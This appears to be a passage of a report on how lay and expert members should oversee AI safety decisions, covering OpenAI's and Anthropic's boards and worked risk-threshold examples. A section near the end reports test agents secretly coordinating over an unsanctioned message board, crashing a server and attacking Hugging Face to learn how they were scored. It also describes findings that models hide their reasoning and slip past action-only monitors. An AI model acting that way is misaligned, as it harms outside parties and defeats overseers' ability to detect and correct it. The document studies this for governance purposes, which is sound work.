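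Lay members who expect AI to progress slowly could be too relaxed about danger, although the usual worry is that they will be too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. Nobody knows who is right, and in the 2022 tournament accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. But a lay member who relies on a gut estimate will put the risk below the decision threshold more often than an expert with the same values, and so will approve more.

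Lay boards may soon be able to get competent forecasts from AI. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be luck. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville 2026) reports a similar finding by the Forecasting Research Institute. However, skill on ordinary questions may not extend to rare disasters. A board that oversees an AI company also shouldn't rely solely on that company's model for forecasts.

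### Two mixed judgments

Many judgments combine questions of fact and value, and it helps to separate these before deciding who should answer them. One example is the English reviewer's worry about repeatedly drawing blood from a distressed baby. Suppose researchers want six samples from each of 30 babies to measure the average level of a drug in their blood.

Deciding how many samples the study needs takes a statistician. Suppose a baby's level varies between samples about as much as average levels vary between babies. With n babies and m samples from each, the variance of the estimate (a measure of its uncertainty) is then proportional to (1 + 1/m)/n. This is 0.039 for 30 babies with six samples each, and 0.038 for 35 babies with three each. By recruiting five more babies, the researchers could therefore halve the number of samples from each and take 105 in all instead of 180.

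A lay member probably couldn't do that calculation, but could prompt it by asking whether fewer samples would be enough. A paediatrician has to say how much blood is safe to take, and nurses and parents know most about the distress. The remaining questions are about values, and the statistician has no special authority on them. One is whether it is better to hurt 35 babies three times each or 30 babies six times. The other is whether the knowledge justifies either, when these babies may not benefit.

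In a biosecurity survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to imagine that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the resulting annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people at 1.25 per cent. The figure fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies made their models hard to trick into helping and the law required sellers of made-to-order genetic material to screen customers and orders. That reduction of 0.85 percentage points would save at least 850 lives a year on average (0.0085 × 100,000).

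Domain experts have to supply those probabilities, and other experts should try to break the safeguards. Lay overseers can check some of the rest by looking at results, for instance by having someone place a suspicious order to see whether the seller refuses it. They are also as entitled as anyone to decide whether saving 850 lives justifies slowing research and refusing requests from honest scientists. Even with the safeguards, the risk would be 0.1 percentage points above the experts' baseline of 0.3 per cent, or at least another 100 deaths a year. Many of those killed would never have used the AI system.

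These estimates could be badly wrong, since the same experts misjudged the virology test. Lay members should therefore ask whether they would make the same decision if the figure were much smaller. If they would want the safeguards even to save 85 lives a year, a tenfold overestimate would not matter. But if they would want them only to save 500 or more, such an error could change their decision, so they need to hear from an opposing expert.

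### Can anyone separate facts from values?

Rudner's argument about inductive risk implies that this division of labour is artificial, because experts' estimates already contain value judgments. Even the statistician's answer about blood samples depends on how precise the result has to be, which depends on how bad a wrong dose would be. The definition of a question can also contain values. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of a harm event counts deaths and financial damage, but not a loss of privacy or a rigged election.

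No clear line separates the judgments that need domain expertise from those that don't, but overseers can manage without one if the experts show how much their choices affect the result. Suppose engineers test an insulin pump 1,000 times and find 12 clearly dangerous failures and 30 doubtful ones. The failure rate is 1.2 per cent if they count none of the doubtful cases and 4.2 per cent if they count them all. However they count, a board with a limit of 5 per cent can release the pump, and a board with a limit of 1 per cent should hold it back. A board with a limit of 2 per cent has to discuss the doubtful cases, and its lay members' views about caution belong in that discussion even though it looks like technical work.

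This helps only with choices that the experts notice and report. If the engineers never tested the pump in hot weather, neither figure will show that. An opposing expert is more likely than a lay member to spot the omission, so the difficulty of separating facts from values is also a reason for more challenge from other experts.

### Can experts supply the values too?

Experts are also members of the public, and some know far more than most people about what is at stake. A cancer doctor, for example, has watched patients choose between a longer life and a more comfortable one. If such doctors weigh risks much as other people do, lay members add little to decisions about values, and a committee might do better to give the lay seats to people who can also interpret the data.

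The Forecasting Research Institute found in spring 2026 that 57.5 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 per cent of the public. Experts may expect more benefit because they know more or because their careers depend on AI, rather than because their values differ. Experts were not more optimistic about every effect, since 68 per cent of them and 67 per cent of the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. A proper test of whether values differ would give both groups the same facts and ask which outcome they preferred.

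Even if experts and lay people had the same values, knowing how likely a harm is doesn't give anyone the right to impose it on others. Experts often gain from approval, through grants, jobs or the satisfaction of seeing the work done, while other people bear the risk. Independent experts avoid the most serious conflicts of interest, but they may still share their colleagues' wish for the research to go ahead.

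One lay member's values are no more representative than one expert's. A committee of experts could commission a survey or a citizen panel on how much risk is acceptable, and publish its decision threshold before it saw any cases. If it announced that it would refuse any trial with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a volunteer, anyone could later compare its decisions with that limit. A committee that wanted to approve a trial could still lower its risk estimate to stay under the limit, and only another expert could catch that.

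## Safety boards at AI companies

Deciding whether to release a new AI model requires most kinds of oversight judgment. Someone has to estimate how dangerous the model is, check that staff ran the tests they promised, and decide how much risk to impose on other people. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the overseers include machine learning researchers, a lawyer, a retired general, a former central banker and an astrophysicist.

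### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI now consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a for-profit company, OpenAI Group. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety at both.

Under an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee effectively has the right to approve the Group's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. In safety decisions, directors must disregard shareholders' profits and consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

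These powers are strong, but their limits are unclear. The agreement explicitly mentions halting releases, though some dangers arise earlier, when staff train and test a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, points out that OpenAI hasn't publicly explained which decisions count as safety and security decisions.

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no resistance, and that its requests for more data had held up other releases. The public doesn't know which models these were or what worried the committee, so the testimony is good evidence that the committee can act but doesn't show whether it acts at the right times.

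Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed a second AI researcher, Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) from 2017 to 2021. He later founded a research nonprofit and worked on testing AI models for the US government. He left OpenAI long enough ago to pass the New York Stock Exchange's three-year test for former employees, but he probably knows some of the people he now oversees.

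OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) names three other members: Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. If all three still serve, two of the five members are AI researchers. Nakasone, a retired general who ran the National Security Agency, is an expert on cyberattacks but a lay member when it comes to training models. D'Angelo, whom Inside Philanthropy also lists on the committee, was Facebook's chief technology officer and may have what Collins and Evans call referred expertise. Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel, is the clearest example of a lay member.

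Most of the Foundation's directors also serve on the Group's board. Kolter and Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board and attend the Group's meetings without a vote. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required at least two such directors within a year, and Christiano was appointed about seven weeks before the deadline. Not For Private Gain also objects that David Vélez and Robin Vince, two recent appointees to both boards, run companies that are prominent customers of OpenAI.

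### Anthropic's board and Trust

A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses most of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic describes the trust as five people with no financial stake in the company who can select and remove part of the board. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that it had four members in October 2026: Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Stubbs, who uses AI in his research every day.

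None of the four trustees has made a career in AI research, so all are lay members on most technical questions about AI. Anthropic (2026) says it wants trustees with expertise in a wide range of areas. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's plan to sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of this job affected his decisions as a trustee. But trustees who may later want a job at the company have a reason not to annoy its executives, even if they own no shares. A ban on taking such jobs for a year or two after leaving the trust would weaken that incentive.

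*Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, lists who elected each director as of October. Holders of common stock chose Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred stock chose Yasmin Razavi. The Trust chose Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Its fourth seat had been vacant since May.

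When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. A vacancy has since left them with three of six votes, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties. Until the Trust fills the seat, its appointees can't win a vote against Amodei on their own.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was the only one of Anthropic's six directors whose main career had been in AI research. Boeing's board had a similar weakness, since its technical knowledge came from the chief executive it was supposed to oversee. Narasimhan may partly make up for this at Anthropic. He has overseen the development of more than 35 medicines, so he should know how a company proves to a sceptical regulator that a product is safe.

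*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the seven founders would hold 50.1 per cent of votes on general shareholder matters under the proposed share sale. The Trust would still elect most directors, but Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule it. Outside investors would therefore have little power to force a release, and the Trust's power to prevent one would depend partly on the founders.

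Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its mission alongside shareholders' returns. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), law professor Stavros Gadinis says this status is meant to let directors refuse an offer so lucrative that an ordinary board would have to accept it. The status protects directors who want to put safety first, but doesn't make them do so. Sharma (2026) suggests in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

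### Other developers

Few other developers give their boards a defined role in AI safety. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria. They found board-level oversight of safety risks at three: OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver, which each scored 90 per cent on this criterion, and Anthropic, which scored 25 per cent. They also note that Anthropic has no designated risk committee, so only two of the twelve companies clearly had one.

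The other nine scored 10 per cent or less. Google DeepMind's policy refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". Meta's mentions a leadership team, and Microsoft's gives authority to senior executives. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, has a "Frontier AI Governance Board", but its members are managers, including the general counsel. xAI's rules for deciding whether to go ahead with a model are vague. Under policies like these, nearly all the overseers work for the company, which matters more than whether they are lay or expert.

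The scores measure what companies promise, which may differ from what they do. Outside directors at Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon could be asking good questions about AI without any policy that requires them to. A high score can also overstate how good a company's oversight is, because a committee with strong powers may still hear about a problem too late.

AI companies could probably improve their governance by copying one another. The median company scored 20 per cent on governance overall, but a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 75. This gap was wider than for any other part of the policies, perhaps because banks and nuclear plants worked out how to run risk committees long ago.

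### Should every member be an expert?

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to oversee safety at US nuclear weapons sites, and the law requires its five members to be respected experts in nuclear safety. They serve five-year terms, have their own technical staff, and may not have significant financial ties to the Energy Department or its contractors.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes an expert board for a hypothetical US government project to build highly capable AI. Congress would give the board legal authority to approve or reject major steps, such as training a new model.

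The best argument for a safety board of five experts is that lay people can't check many of the most important answers, such as whether a test could have revealed everything a dangerous model can do. The experts could also debate that question among themselves without waiting for management to explain the basics.

The nuclear board sends recommendations to the Energy Secretary, who must publicly accept or reject them. The board's experts assess the danger, and the Secretary, who answers to an elected president, weighs it against cost and national defence. An AI safety board that can veto a release does both jobs. The nuclear example therefore supports giving decision-makers an expert panel whose advice they must answer in public, but not necessarily filling every seat on an AI safety board with experts.

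Nuclear experts have decades of operating records and a good understanding of the physics, so many of their estimates don't depend on intuition. AI researchers have forecast AI progress better than the public has, but they have still made large errors, and nobody has practice at predicting an AI catastrophe.

An all-expert board could also lack independence. Much of the relevant experience comes from working at a handful of AI companies, so the board could be full of former colleagues with the same blind spots. Studies of American community banks found that those with many bankers on the board failed more often, but only under uncertainty, which is normal in AI.

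Lay members of a mixed board may simply follow the most confident expert. Having at least two independent experts reduces this risk, since one can challenge the other in front of everyone. OpenAI's committee meets that standard if Christiano counts as independent despite his past job. In October 2026, neither Anthropic's board nor its Trust had an independent AI researcher.

### A release decision from briefing to vote

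Suppose a company wants to release a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. Safeguards should stop criminals from using it to plan attacks. A committee of five can approve the release or delay it for three months, long enough to fix any fault in the safeguards.

Management might tell a safety board that testers tried to get past the safeguards 300 times and never succeeded. Safeguards that fail once in every 1,000 attempts, on average, would still have a 74 per cent chance of stopping all 300 (0.999^300), but they would almost certainly let criminals through if they made 10,000 attempts. A lay member can ask how many attempts criminals would make, but the board needs a statistician to work out which failure rates the test can rule out and a security expert to judge whether the testers tried hard enough.

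The company's staff put the probability of a major attack at 0.5 per cent, while an outside evaluator with the same access puts it at 3 per cent. The committee's experts should question both to find out why their estimates differ. The staff may have assumed, for example, that criminals wouldn't share a successful trick with one another.

Next the committee has to weigh the losses. Suppose a major attack would do $10 billion of damage. Delay would cost users $100 million, because they would find and fix weaknesses in their own software later, and would cost the company $400 million in profit. Using the formula G/(G + L), where G is the loss from delaying a safe model and L the loss from releasing a dangerous one, the decision threshold depends on what members count:

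| What a member counts | G | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' losses only | $100 million | $10 billion | 1.0% |
| Users' losses and the company's profit | $500 million | $10 billion | 4.8% |
| Users' losses, with three times the weight | $300 million | $10 billion | 2.9% |
| Users' losses, with twice the weight on damage | $100 million | $20 billion | 0.5% |

If the evaluator's figure of 3 per cent is right, a board that gives full weight to the company's profit should release the model, while one that ignores profit should delay it. OpenAI's directors have to ignore profit in this decision and Anthropic's may consider it, so the two boards could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. The difference may be smaller in practice, because an OpenAI director could argue that the mission depends on revenue, and an Anthropic director could give profit very little weight.

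A lay member who counts only users' losses can vote without deciding which estimate is right. If the member thinks the evaluator's estimate has a probability w of being correct, and otherwise trusts the staff's, the member's own estimate is 0.5 + 2.5w per cent. This is above the 1 per cent threshold when w is more than 0.2, so the member should vote to delay if the evaluator has more than a one-in-five chance of being right.

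Before a safety board votes on releasing a model, lay members can compare version numbers to make sure the evaluator tested the version the company plans to release. They can ask for records that show whether monitoring was on during the tests, whether any staff objected, and whether management met the conditions of the last approval. They should ask to read the evaluator's own report, because management may have left something out of its summary.

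Before any discussion, each member could write down an estimate of the risk and the highest risk they would accept, so that the lay members don't just adopt the chair's view. Even if the members then agree on 1.75 per cent, halfway between two estimates, a member who would accept at most 1 per cent will vote to delay the release, and one who would accept up to 2.9 per cent will vote for it.

This method works less well for the worst dangers. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimates a 4 per cent risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI within a year and 15 per cent within three, which implies about 6 per cent a year in the second and third years. He stresses that the numbers express a subjective belief and don't come from a precise model. They also don't refer to any particular release.

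Suppose one release added a 1 in 25,000 risk of catastrophe, a thousandth of the first year's risk. If a catastrophe would kill 4 billion people, that release would cause 160,000 deaths on average. If the added risk were 1 in 250,000, the average would be 16,000. No existing test could distinguish between these two probabilities, so better estimates alone won't settle the vote. The committee also has to assign a burden of proof, as courts do, by deciding whether management must show that the model is safe or critics must show that it is dangerous. Lay members have as much right as experts to help make that choice.

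### When the company doesn't understand its own models

A committee can follow this procedure only if it hears about the danger. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own staff had several warnings of a serious problem and didn't understand them.

OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and had tried to isolate them from one another. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated in August, found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

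Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events from public disclosures. The agents had been using a message board since 12 May, and a team noticed the board that month but didn't understand its significance. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to a test of the agents, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed testing three days later. After the agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. Its monitors, which read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, had not been running on these tests.

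OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation. In September, Not For Private Gain still didn't know whether the committee had heard about any of the earlier warnings.

The information-cost theory of boards assumes that insiders know things outsiders don't. Here the insiders had the pieces of information but hadn't put them together, so a director who asked management whether anything was wrong might have received an honest but false answer. If someone had mentioned the message board, a lay member could have asked why supposedly isolated agents were talking to one another, though an expert would have been more likely to see how much the answer mattered.

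Part-time directors couldn't have found the problem by reading the raw records. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and one person spending 20 seconds on each would need nearly ten 40-hour weeks. Directors also can't meet every time a server crashes, but they can set rules in advance, such as requiring staff to stop a test and tell the committee's chair whenever an agent gets onto the internet without permission. A lay member could later check from the dates whether staff had obeyed.

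Overseeing such tests is likely to get harder. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that leading models increasingly solve difficult problems without visible reasoning. They are also better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated computer systems, recent ones more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

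This trend may hurt lay overseers most. Models write their reasoning mostly in ordinary language, so a director who can't program may still recognise a plan to hide something. If that reasoning disappears, directors will be left with records of the model's actions and measurements of its internal activity, which usually take an expert to interpret. Human judges of AI debates had the same trouble interpreting evidence when it was computer code instead of a story.

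The encouraging results from juries are a poor guide to how lay directors will do at an AI company, because the company has nothing like a court's process for establishing facts. The boards of Boeing and Theranos are a closer comparison. Evidence about how lay people judge questions of values applies better to AI companies. The citizen panels that considered how much accuracy to give up for an explanation didn't need access to a company's secrets, and neither would a panel that considered how much risk is acceptable.

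Speaking to the committee directly lets staff bypass management. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the committee and two other bodies a week after OpenAI fired them. They had worked on safety, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation. They deny leaking information to the press or knowingly breaking the company's rules, and warn that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an interest in defending their conduct, but the committee could test the warning by surveying staff anonymously.

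The committee's sources inside the company can also change without the public knowing for sure what happened. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI insists the team remains. An outsider can't easily tell which account is right, but a committee with its own staff could find out who now does the work.

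### Evidence for each design choice

No study has compared AI safety boards with different designs, so all the evidence comes from other fields or from single cases. The only support for some design choices is that similar bodies use them, and nobody seems to have measured whether those choices lead to better decisions.

| Design choice | Closest evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| At least two independent experts | Bank boards and the TGN1412 trial | Moderate, but only from correlations and cases |
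| Technical staff who answer to the board | The nuclear safety board | Analogy alone |
| Opposing briefings | Mock trials and debates between AI systems | Experiments with mixed results |
| Direct access to evaluators | METR's investigation at OpenAI | One relevant case |
| Written reasons | The Energy Secretary's public replies | Analogy alone |
| Fixed terms | The nuclear board and interviews with ethics committee members | Analogy alone |

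The evidence on experts compares having some with having none, so it doesn't identify an ideal share. AI safety covers several fields, and someone who understands how models learn may know little about viruses or power grids. A board of five can't have two experts in each field, so it will have to get some of its expertise from staff and consultants.

Technical staff are probably the most useful addition, though there is no direct evidence for this, because part-time directors can't read most of what they need to know. Under the California agreement, OpenAI's Group must already provide the staff and research access that OpenAI's Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board has the final word if they disagree. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to oversight. The Foundation would do better to hire its own staff than to borrow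 the Group's, because borrowed staff would have to return to the managers they had criticised.

In an opposing briefing, someone would be assigned to argue against a release. In mock trials, opposing experts sometimes made people doubt good and bad research alike, so the briefing should identify a specific fault and show the evidence for it. A company could test this cheaply by planting errors in some old release files and giving the full set to people with backgrounds like its directors'. Only some of these people would also get opposing briefings. If the briefings work, people who get them should reject more of the flawed files without rejecting more of the sound ones.

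METR's investigation is the closest there has been to a real trial of evaluator access. Within weeks, outsiders had established roughly how many agents took part and a likely motive, which was to learn how OpenAI scored the test. But they depended on OpenAI for access and began only after the attack. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had promised to let outside evaluators publish findings without interference. According to Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly committed in September 2026 to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic also plans to have evaluators inside the company. Boards could make this access more useful by receiving the evaluators' reports directly, before management edits them.

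Written reasons would let others see whether a board applies the same threshold each time, though they wouldn't necessarily make the board stricter. Anthropic explained its reasons at length when it dropped a promise to pause development even if its competitors didn't. Outsiders could at least judge that argument, whereas Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened some commitments without a clear justification. A board could keep security details private for a time and still publish its risk estimate, its threshold and how each member voted.

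The case for fixed terms is the least certain. A long term protects members who annoy management and gives lay members time to learn. Term limits would bring in newcomers, but the board would lose experience, as an ethics committee does when it limits terms. Anthropic's trustees serve for one year and choose their own successors, so a trustee who wants to stay needs the support of the other trustees. This protects them from management better than one might expect from such a short term, but it does little to bring in people who disagree with the group.
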